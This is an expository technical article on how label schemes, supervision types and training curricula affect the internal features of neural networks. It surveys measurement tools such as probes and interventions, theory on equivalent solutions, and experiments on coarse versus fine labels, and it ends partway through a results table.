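# How supervision, label schemes and training curricula shape the features neural networks learn

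## What features are and how training signals reach them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, by passing it through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the outputs match some signal. As this happens, the inner layers come to carry information that nobody programmed into them, such as whether the photograph contains fur, an ear or grass. How much the choice of signal determines this information is an open question, and it matters to anyone who tries to understand a network by examining its inner layers.

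Suppose four networks start with the same weights and train on the same animal photographs. The first learns from labels that call every dog "dog". The second learns from breed names, so a poodle and a beagle have different labels. The third learns from captions, such as "a wet dog shaking itself on a beach". The fourth learns from the pictures alone, through a task that needs no human annotation. The four may end up representing different things. The breed network might distinguish kinds of ear that the dog network ignores, and perhaps only the caption network would represent the beach. Or they may learn much the same features and differ only in how early in training each feature appears.

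Researchers have run versions of this comparison on real photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) introduced ImageNet-Captions, which pairs images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with their original titles, descriptions and tags from the photo-sharing site Flickr. This allows networks to be trained on the same images with either class labels or text. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) used about 120,000 images from another collection, COCO, where each image has object labels and five human-written captions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a similar one trained on only four very broad classes.

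### Representations and features

A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer of a network. In a layer with D units, one photograph gives D numbers, and N photographs give a table with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this table.

A feature is a property of the input, such as shape or breed, that the representation carries. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, describe it as a function that takes the input and returns the feature's value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other meanings from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, including a single unit, a direction in the space of activity patterns,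 and a node in a diagram of the network's computation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain much of the confusion with a distinction philosophers draw between the content of a representation (floppy ears) and its vehicle (the unit or direction that responds to floppy ears).

The content sense of "feature" is more useful for comparing training regimes, because unit 17 of one network has no natural counterpart in another, but both networks may encode ear shape. This sense also leaves open whether the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes causal relevance in its definition of a feature, whereas Lampinen and colleagues leave it out for the practical reason that it cannot be verified at every step of training. Leaving it out also helps when comparing regimes, because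 two regimes might produce the same features but differ in which ones the network uses.

### From the output error to the earlier layers

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined individual units of InceptionV1, a network that classifies ImageNet images. It found curve detectors in the early layers and, in later layers, detectors for floppy ears and for dog heads from any angle. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes but no class for floppy ears, so the network must have learned the ear detector indirectly.

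The mechanism is back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out for networks with hidden layers, meaning layers whose desired states are "not specified by the task". Let dⱼ be the desired activity of output unit j (1 for the right label, 0 for the others) and yⱼ its actual activity. The error, or loss, on one example is

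E = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

and its derivative with respect to the output is yⱼ − dⱼ. Each unit's activity is a smooth function of its total input, xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ, where the yᵢ are activities in the layer below and the wⱼᵢ are weights. The chain rule then gives, in order:

- the effect of the total input: ∂E/∂xⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) · dyⱼ/dxⱼ
- the effect of a weight: ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ
- the effect of a unit in the layer below: ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ · wⱼᵢ

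The last line gives the derivative of the error with respect to the lower layer's outputs, as yⱼ − dⱼ did for the top layer, so the same steps repeat down to the input. Each weight then changes by a small amount, opposite in sign to its derivative. Most networks today use other loss functions, but their derivatives are still computed backward through the layers in this way.

The label d enters this calculation once, at the top. What reaches a hidden unit is a sum over everything above it, and that sum depends on the current weights and on the input as much as on the label. Under "dog" labels a poodle and a beagle have the same target, so no term in the loss rewards telling them apart. At a hidden layer no term forbids it either, and ear shape may well help to separate dogs from cats. Breed labels add errors that only a distinction between breeds can reduce. One would therefore expect breed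 to be easier to find in the second network, but it doesn't follow that the first network lacks it. (In the last layer there is a pull towards uniformity, neural collapse, in which the representations of training examples with the same label converge towards a single point.)

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as "Colin has aunt …". The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and 12 units for relationships, and it was trained on 100 of the 104 possible statements. The input units for people connected to the rest of the network through six hidden units. After training, one of the six separated English from Italian, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Neither the inputs nor the targets specified these properties, but encoding them helped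 reduce the error. The network also completed the four remaining statements correctly.

### Labels, self-supervision and curricula

Supervision is the signal that training pushes a network to match, such as labels, captions or human judgements of similarity. With labels, a designer chooses a label scheme, which is the set of labels and the way it divides the data. Schemes differ in how many labels they have and how those labels relate, for instance whether "poodle" and "beagle" both fall under "dog". Label granularity is how finely the scheme divides the data. A scheme also determines what counts as a mistake. Confusing a poodle with a beagle is not a mistake if both are labelled "dog", but under a flat list of breeds and vehicles it is penalised as much as calling the poodle a bus.

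Self-supervised learning gets its training signal from the data itself. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. SimCLR, a method for images, makes two altered copies of each picture, using changes such as cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and other pictures differently. The choice of alterations helps determine which features the network learns, as labels do in supervised learning. If the recolouring is random, colour no longer helps the network match the copies. CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to match pictures with their captions, uses a similar contrast but depends on text that people wrote.

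A curriculum is a deliberate order, or a changing mixture, of training examples or tasks. For example, a network might train on clear photographs before cluttered ones, or learn "dog" before the individual breeds, with the total data unchanged. Training is path-dependent if the final network depends on the order of the data as well as its total content. Even without a curriculum, gradient-based training tends to learn simple features first and to prefer them, which is known as simplicity bias. The training regime is the combination of data, supervision, order, optimiser (the rule that turns derivatives into weight changes) and duration.

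### Four kinds of difference

The dog network and the breed network could differ with respect to ear shape in several ways. Ear shape may be decodable in only one of them. A feature is decodable if a simple classifier can read its value from the representation, whether or not the network uses it. Ear shape may also be decodable in both networks but differ in feature strength, the share of the variance in the representation that its value explains. The networks may differ in causal use. A network uses a feature if changing the feature's representation changes the output as expected. Or they may differ only in timing, with ear shape appearing after one pass through the data in one network and after twenty in the other.

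These can differ in practice, and much of the confusion about whether supervision "changes the features" comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

### The measuring tools

A linear probe tests whether a feature can be decoded linearly from a network's representations. To test for ear shape, one freezes the network, collects its representations h for pictures whose ear shape is known, fits a linear classifier ŷ = g(Wh + b), and checks it on pictures it has not seen. High accuracy can mislead, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control task in which the probe has to learn random labels from the same representations. If the probe scores 90% on ear shape and 55% on the random labels, the difference of 35 points, called selectivity, is a better guide than the accuracy alone. An untrained network is another useful baseline. Lampinen and colleagues gave a network 32 binary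 inputs and had it report, among other things, the value of one of them. A probe could decode that value with at least 98% accuracy before the network had been trained. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that information is absent, because information can be present without being linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes these two properties from each other and from the complexity of the decoder needed to extract the information.

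Variance explained measures strength, and it runs the regression the other way, from the feature to the representation. With φ for the representation after subtracting its mean, f for the feature's value and W for the best linear fit, the share is

R² = 1 − E‖Wf − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²

where E now stands for the average over inputs. Imagine a layer with two units. Ear shape moves one of them between −3 and +3, coat colour moves the other between −1 and +1, and the two vary independently. The variances are 9 and 1, so ear shape explains 90% of the total and coat colour 10%, though a probe would read both perfectly. Such gaps occur in trained networks: Lampinen and colleagues found that features easy to compute usually explain more variance than hard ones that the network reports equally well.

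Representational similarity is a score of how alike two networks arrange the same inputs. Computing it doesn't require a list of features in advance, but it does require deciding which arrangements count as the same. If one network puts dogs at (0, 1) and cats at (1, 0), and another puts dogs at (1, 0) and cats at (0, 1), the two look opposite when compared unit by unit, yet the distances between pictures are identical. Most measures therefore ignore the order of the units, and many ignore rotations. Some ignore any invertible linear change. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that this is too permissive, because all full-rank representations then count as equal when there are more units than inputs. Scores based on distances also give more weight to strong features. Removing coat colour from the two-unit example hardly changes four of the six distances between its four points.

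Testing whether a network uses a direction requires changing the network's activity along it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this in Llama-2-7B, a language model, with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They took one person born in the 1920s, for example, and another born in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's activity along one direction with the second's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The direction from an ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years in the probe's training data best, but swapping along it left the error at 13.7 squared decades, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights gave a direction that cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction chosen directly for its effect on the output. So a probe can fit well and still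 find a direction that the network does not use, even when a usable direction exists.

A network can also use a feature that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects and keeps a separate vector for each patch of the picture. In the middle layers, moving one object's vector from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, though probes recovered the count poorly from such vectors. In the final layers, probes read the count from them with over 90% accuracy, but moving them didn't change the answer. Researchers can also erase a feature by removing the component of h along the probe's direction. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged output after such an erasure doesn't show that the network wasn't using the feature, since it may hold a second copy.

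All of these tools except the similarity score start from a feature that the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder helps to find others. It is a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, and its training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty on the items' activity. This is useful because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and a good dictionary would have a separate item for each. But the autoencoder is itself trained, and Barez and colleagues list instability between random starts among its known failures, so a network may have a feature that its dictionary lacks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that accurate reconstruction and readable items do not guarantee that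 the items matter causally.

### Which comparison supports which claim

| Claim about two regimes | Measurement | What it needs beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is decodable in only one network | The same kind of probe, layer and unseen inputs for both | An untrained network and a control task |
| A feature is stronger in one network | Variance explained on the same inputs | Inputs in which the features vary independently |
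| Only one network uses a feature | The same intervention in both | A check for second copies where nothing changes |
| A feature appears earlier in one network | Measurements at many points in training | Comparison at equal steps and at equal accuracy |

All four need several runs per regime, because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights still differ somewhat internally. They also need everything but the signal to stay fixed, which is difficult. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* found that CLIP's usual image alterations, only resizing and cropping, lowered its accuracy on new tasks by 10% on average compared with richer ones, and that SimCLR lost 50% under the same restriction. If each method had kept its usual alterations, the comparison would have mixed the effect of captions with the effect of cropping.

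A difference between two networks halfway through training may be only a difference in timing, so it does not show that one regime leaves a network with lasting features that another does not. One remedy is to train both networks to convergence, judged by the representation as well as by accuracy. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, the variance explained by an easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, easy features still explained more variance than hard ones when accuracy levelled off, but hard features explained slightly more at convergence.

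When training to convergence is impractical, both networks can go through an identical final phase. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) trained one image network on class labels and another on captions, then trained both further on the same classification task with matched budgets. A difference that remains after such a phase cannot come from the final task. It may still be shrinking, though, and checking that requires a longer final phase.

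## Why identical outputs can rest on different internal features

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different internal features. So matching their accuracy, or even their individual answers, doesn't guarantee that their features match. This is easiest to prove for a network simple enough that one can write down all its solutions.

### Many solutions to one task

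Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

In the two-layer linear network ŷ = W₂W₁x, x is the input, h = W₁x is the hidden representation and ŷ is the output. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x, the same as before, but the hidden representation changes from h to Qh. If Q is a rotation, the distances and angles between hidden vectors stay the same. If Q stretches or shears the space, they can change, and vectors that were far apart can end up close together.

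The weights have more freedom than this when the inputs contain information that the task doesn't need. W₁ can carry that information into the hidden layer, as long as W₂ discards it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error, and singled out four classes of solution. In the table, X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

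| Class | What it minimises, among the best fits | Similarities between hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing further | Almost unrestricted |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost unrestricted |
| Minimum-representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum-weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the data |

To show how loosely solving a task constrains hidden representations, Braun and colleagues took a task in which the network places items in a hierarchy, and found weights that solve it while the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. In minimum-norm solutions, the data determine every similarity between hidden vectors, and only a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement remains free. In the hierarchy task, minimum-representation-norm solutions give items more similar hidden vectors the closer they are in the hierarchy, while in minimum-weight-norm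 solutions the similarities reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between inputs. Braun and colleagues call representations task-specific when the data fix their similarities in this way, and task-agnostic when the similarities depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network has.

The label scheme strongly affects the hidden vectors in minimum-norm solutions. Suppose the inputs are a poodle, a beagle and a cat, each with its own input unit. If both dogs have the label "dog", the formulas give the poodle and the beagle the same hidden vector, at right angles to the cat's. If each breed has its own label, all three vectors are at right angles. A general solution for the "dog" labels can still represent the two dogs differently, for instance with a hidden unit that responds only to poodles and has an outgoing weight of zero. That unit doesn't affect the output, but it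 adds to the norm, so a minimum-norm solution can't contain it. The shared label therefore removes the difference between the dogs only when combined with a preference for small weights or small activity.

### A worked example

Let a dog have the input (1, 0) and a cat the input (0, 1), and let each target equal its input, so that W₂W₁ must be the identity matrix. Writing matrices row by row, one solution is

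W₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]] and W₂ = [[1, −10], [0, 10]]

The hidden vectors are the columns of W₁, which are (1, 0) for the dog and (1, 0.1) for the cat. Their cosine similarity is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so the two animals are almost the same by this measure. W₂ still produces exactly the right outputs. For the cat, it computes 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 and 10 × 0.1 = 1.

In the simplest minimum-norm solution, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix. The hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0 between them, and the other minimum-norm solutions only rotate or reflect this pair. The skewed network is the same solution after a change of basis by Q = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]].

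The skewed network needs weights of 10 to magnify the tiny difference between its hidden vectors. If the 0.1 in W₁ drifts to 0.2, the output for the cat changes from (0, 1) to (−1, 2). The same drift in the corresponding weight of the minimum-norm network changes the output from (0, 1) to (0, 1.1).

For noise in all the weights at once, add a random matrix Ξ₁ to W₁ and Ξ₂ to W₂. The output then changes by

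W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

So W₂ amplifies the noise in W₁, and the hidden activity W₁x amplifies the noise in W₂. The average size of the last term is the same for every solution. With suitably scaled noise and P training examples, Braun and colleagues obtained an expected loss of

(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

where c doesn't depend on the solution. This is smallest for exactly the minimum-representation-norm solutions, so the networks most robust to noise in their weights must have task-specific representations. In the example, the two norms add up to 2.01 + 201 = 203.01 for the skewed network and 2 + 2 = 4 for the minimum-norm network. If the noise on every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the skewed network's loss averages about 1.02 and the minimum-norm network's about 0.02. A network that output zeros for both animals would have a loss of only 0.5.

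Noise in the inputs does not distinguish between these networks. An input x + ξ changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, which depends only on the product of the two matrices, and Q cancels out of the product. In the example, both networks pass the noise on unchanged. Generalisation error doesn't distinguish between them either, because an unseen input also goes through W₂W₁. Requiring the lowest possible test error can determine the function the network computes, but not how that function is split between W₁ and W₂.

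### What this means for comparing networks

These results describe solutions regardless of the algorithm that finds them, so they don't show which ones training reaches. But common training methods tend to favour low-norm solutions. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights directly. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards robust, low-norm solutions may explain why separately trained networks, and even brains, often have similar representations. This pressure might also contribute to the agreement between large models trained on different objectives.

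They also followed random walks among equally good solutions, changing the weights in steps that left the output the same. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a walk soon failed. Correlations between the similarity structures of task-agnostic solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even when the solutions computed the same function. Task-specific solutions gave stable scores, but a minimum-weight-norm solution and a minimum-representation-norm solution for the same function still didn't match perfectly. This is a problem for any comparison of training regimes. If a caption network uses more weight decay than a label network, a low similarity score between them may come mostly from that difference rather than from the captions.

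Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, although nobody has a complete description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity on 1,024 training images so that the activity resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same. Preserving labels is a weaker constraint than preserving exact outputs, so they also tried changes that keep the outputs identical, such as duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Most of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, consistent with the linear theory. The MNIST network had started from small random weights and had a task-specific representation before the intervention, so the experiment shows that the elephant representation is possible,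 not that training usually produces such representations.

### Agreement on coarse and fine tasks

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, ask how much more two networks must have in common as the task on which they agree becomes more detailed. They start from a measure of how far a representation Z helps to predict a label Y when the predictor has to come from a fixed family V, such as all linear classifiers:

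I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

The first term is the lowest prediction loss that any member of V can reach without Z as input, and the second is the lowest that any member can reach with Z as input. The difference is the usable information, which depends on V because not all information is linearly decodable.

Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the label that the other lacks. Stitching tests this by training a small connecting layer that feeds one network's representation into the other network's output stage. Almudévar and Ortega require stitches that work in both directions, because a stitch can succeed in one direction even when the representations are not functionally similar. For example, a layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself makes the conversion, but the output may have lost information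 that the input had.

Functional similarity on a task provably guarantees functional similarity on any coarser version of it. If neither network has information about an animal's breed that the other lacks, neither can have such information about whether the animal is a dog, because the breed already determines that. But two networks can be functionally similar on the coarser task and still differ on the finer one. For example, suppose there are four breeds of dog, one for each combination of floppy or upright ears with a dark or light coat. One network represents "dog" and ear shape, and another represents "dog" and coat colour. Both can tell dogs from cats perfectly, but identifying one of four equally common breeds takes two bits of information, and each network has one bit that the other lacks.

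Two networks that both label an image "dog" can still differ in ways that agreeing on the breed would rule out. Even if they agree on the breed, they can differ in, say, how they represent the grass behind the dog. As tasks get finer, the limit is reconstructing the whole input, and two networks that agree on that task also agree on every other task that the input determines.

Two networks agree, in this argument, only if they give the same output for every input. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because two networks that each score 50% on breeds may be getting different breeds right. Networks can also hold the same information in representations with different geometry. In the worked example, the matrix Q converts one network's hidden vectors into the other's and Q⁻¹ converts them back, so an unrestricted linear classifier can extract the same information from either. But the geometry differs,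 because rotation alone can't turn one representation into the other.

### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

Braun and colleagues built their strange solutions on purpose, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised ones. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, for example by computing the left and right halves of a symmetric face separately. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing someone's hair colour also changes the trees behind them. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and little interference between concepts.

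The evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden unit's activity over the same pixels shows what that unit computes, so we can see the whole internal representation, which is impossible for a language model.

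Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and recombined the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units or connections. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. There was no target picture, but over many generations people bred pictures of recognisable things, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

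Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a conventional layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained this architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two skulls look identical.

The pictures of the hidden units differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network trained by gradient descent has a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. The networks for the butterfly and the apple differed in similar ways.

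Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time across a range of values and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the networks trained by gradient descent, changing one weight mostly smears the picture or breaks its symmetry. For publication, they picked sweeps that showed each method at its best while remaining typical, and they released the complete set. The comparison rests on people's judgement of what counts as a meaningful change. The noise test of Braun and colleagues, by contrast, measures only how far the output moves, and a wink may produce as much pixel error as a smear.

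Because any Q leaves the outputs unchanged, the trained skull network could have tidy features that are spread across its units. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They plotted the principal components of each layer, the directions in which its activity varies most, instead of single units. They also moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one describes the hidden layer. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. Networks with only ReLU units, the standard kind that pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise, looked disorganised too, so the unusual mixture of activation functions in the Picbreeder networks doesn't explain the disorganisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can be equivalent on observed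 data but may disagree once someone intervenes on them.

### What the skull comparison leaves open

The experiment shows convincingly that two very different representations can produce the same picture. It is much weaker evidence about why the representations differ, because nearly everything about the training regime differed too. The evolved network grew from a small one, had no fixed target, and was selected by people who may like symmetry. Its ancestors produced symmetric pictures long before they produced skulls, and Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the network's organisation to this order of discovery. They also mention an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), in which NEAT evolved networks to reproduce specific Picbreeder pictures and the resulting networks were far larger than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters, rather than gradient descent, though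 network size is only an indirect sign of how a network is organised.

Architecture may also explain the difference. The evolved networks have few connections, whereas the layered copies let gradient descent use every connection between neighbouring layers. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original sparse skull network from new random weights, all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the picture. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, where they kept the evolved wiring pattern, drew new values for the remaining weights and trained them with the Adam optimiser. Many of the resulting features were symmetric about the vertical axis. This organisation was partial and depended on the settings, but it came from gradient descent on a fixed target.

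Do and colleagues started with densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units whose activity closely resembled that of another unit in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. To score the results, they disturbed each weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. At the same number of weights, three other pruning methods scored zero, while theirs scored above zero on all three pictures. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers.

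This makes it hard to attribute the disorder in the skull network to the training signal alone. But the score has a weakness, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test as easily as one that controls the mouth. Do and colleagues' theory is also less persuasive than their experiments. They derive an upper limit on the share of good solutions that are well organised, which can show that such solutions are rare in wide networks. They also argue that almost all solutions are well organised at the ideal size, but an upper limit can't show that.

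Rerunning Picbreeder while changing one factor at a time would be more informative. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) goes some way towards this by rebuilding the system with vision-language models in place of the human visitors, but it aimed to recreate the conditions of the search, not the quality of the representations.

Another limitation is that each network learns only one picture. A network that has to draw a thousand different skulls might gain more from a single mechanism for symmetry, but Kumar and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. Their evidence for fracture in language models is behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for different objects would explain this, but so would one shared mechanism that receives poor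 input in the animal case. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could reflect either a unified mechanism or fractured ones that cover more cases.

### Unified factored organizers

If gradient descent can reach better-organised solutions, a suitable penalty might steer it there. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested this idea. The group includes two of the people behind the original hypothesis, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. Their unified factored organizer is a small autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it. Here its input is the activity of the main network. The main network trains on

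L = L_task + λ(t) · L_aux

where L_aux is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and λ(t) rises from zero early in training. The main network therefore has to solve its task with activity that is easy to compress. Rescaling the activity to unit variance stops it from cheating by making the activity small. The autoencoder, for its part, learns only from the activity that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns that it is there to discourage.

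On the Picbreeder butterfly, some networks trained with the penalty had visibly more regular and symmetric units than those trained without it. Sheppard and colleagues report that the outcome varied with the random starting weights, and both successful networks they present drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. The outputs are therefore close but not identical, and the improvement was again judged by eye.

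In their second test, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on division modulo 97. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and half for validation. On tasks like this, a network may fit the training problems quickly but start solving new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps, over eight runs, before the transformer solved 99% of the validation problems. In these rows, the organizer acts on the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each position in the sequence draws on the others, and handles one attention connection at a time.

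| Training | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer without weight decay | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

The organizer made the transformer about 12 times faster with weight decay and 114 times faster without it. These were the best results from four versions. With weight decay, the others made it 2 to 7.5 times faster, and without weight decay, one version succeeded in only one run out of eight. These speedups don't include the extra computation the organizer needs at each step.

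Some of the benefit appears even when the organizer has learned nothing about good representations. In a version that considers a whole layer's attention at once, an autoencoder with fixed random weights reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, and a trained one reduced it to 13,000. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that even a random bottleneck pushes the network to treat all the problems in a few shared ways. But in the version that considers one connection at a time, the untrained autoencoder prevented seven of the eight runs from succeeding within 150,000 steps.

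These large effects are on how soon the networks learn. The transformer with weight decay alone also solved the validation problems in every run, and its internal patterns had become highly regular by then. The experiment therefore supports the idea that pressure towards regular activity helps a network generalise sooner. It doesn't establish that the slower networks end up with worse features, which is what the skull comparison suggests.

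Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large models. Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which Sheppard and colleagues cite, suggests that network representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Sheppard and colleagues also point to orderly structures that others have found in language models, such as those for days of the week and colours. But they also cite an 18.3% drop in GPT-5's instruction-following after changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data is scarce. Testing this would require a better measure of fracture, because a representation that researchers can't interpret may be unfamiliar rather than disorganised.

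## Coarse and fine labels

A network that can name dog breeds can also tell dogs from cats, because adding up its probabilities for all the breeds gives its probability for "dog". Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, use this to split the loss on fine labels into two parts:

L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class

Suppose a network classifies an image of a poodle and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to poodle, 0.3 to beagle and 0.2 to cat. Its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the only labels were "dog" and "cat", the loss would be −ln(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.22. The remaining −ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.47 comes from confusing the poodle with a beagle, so it disappears under the coarse labels. The evidence is mixed on how well networks trained with coarse labels learn features that only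 distinguish breeds.

### Learning only what the subclasses share

Hong, Cui and colleagues proved in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) that a network trained on coarse labels can learn almost nothing of the features of subclasses. They developed the theory in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). In their model, an image is a set of patches, each a vector of d numbers. In a picture of a poodle, some patches contain a feature v₊ that all dogs share, about as many contain a feature that only poodles have, and the rest are noise. A patch that contains a feature v has the form αv + ζ, where α is close to 1 and ζ is random noise. All the features have the same length and are at right angles to each other.

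In a picture of a poodle, the dog feature and the poodle feature are equally prominent. But if the dataset has k dog breeds, the dog feature appears about k times as often across it as the poodle feature.

The model also includes hard images, which lack their class's shared feature and contain weak traces of the other class's shared feature and one very noisy patch. A close-up of fur might be an example. To classify such an image correctly, the network has to respond to the breed's own feature.

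The network has two layers with ReLU units, and it trains by gradient descent on easy images only. The theorems cover polynomial training time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of d. Theorists commonly use this limit to represent the longest feasible training.

- With coarse labels, and with k at least some power of log d, the network reaches nearly zero training loss and nearly zero error on easy test images. On hard images, its probability of error stays above a positive constant throughout polynomial time.
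- With fine labels, and with k no larger than d^0.4, the network reaches nearly zero error on both easy and hard images within polynomial time.

The proof tracks how strongly the network's units respond to each feature. At the random start, a few units respond to each feature, and the responses to shared and breed features are about equally strong. Under coarse labels, each training step strengthens the response to the shared feature about k times as much as the response to any one breed's feature, because the shared feature occurs k times as often. Once the shared feature is enough to classify the training images, the loss and its gradients become small and the responses grow more slowly. By then the response to the shared feature is of order log d, and the response to a breed's feature is at most of order (log d)/k, which vanishes as d grows. Under breed labels, the output for "poodle"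 is trained on poodle pictures in which both features are equally common, so the responses to both grow at similar rates.

The result shows that the network's response to breed features becomes very weak and that the network can't rely on them, but it doesn't establish whether a probe could still decode them. The absence of hard training images also matters a great deal, because if some images lacked the shared feature, even the label "dog" would reward the network for detecting breeds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their setting exaggerates the effect, but they suggest that real networks may still overfit a finite dataset before they learn the rarer features.

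### Experiments with finer labels

Hong and colleagues also trained vision transformers on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 21,843 labels arranged in a hierarchy. They made the labels coarser by replacing each one with a label some levels higher in the hierarchy. They then trained each network further on ordinary ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Labels in pretraining | Accuracy on ImageNet |
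|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |
| No ImageNet21k pretraining | 77.91% |

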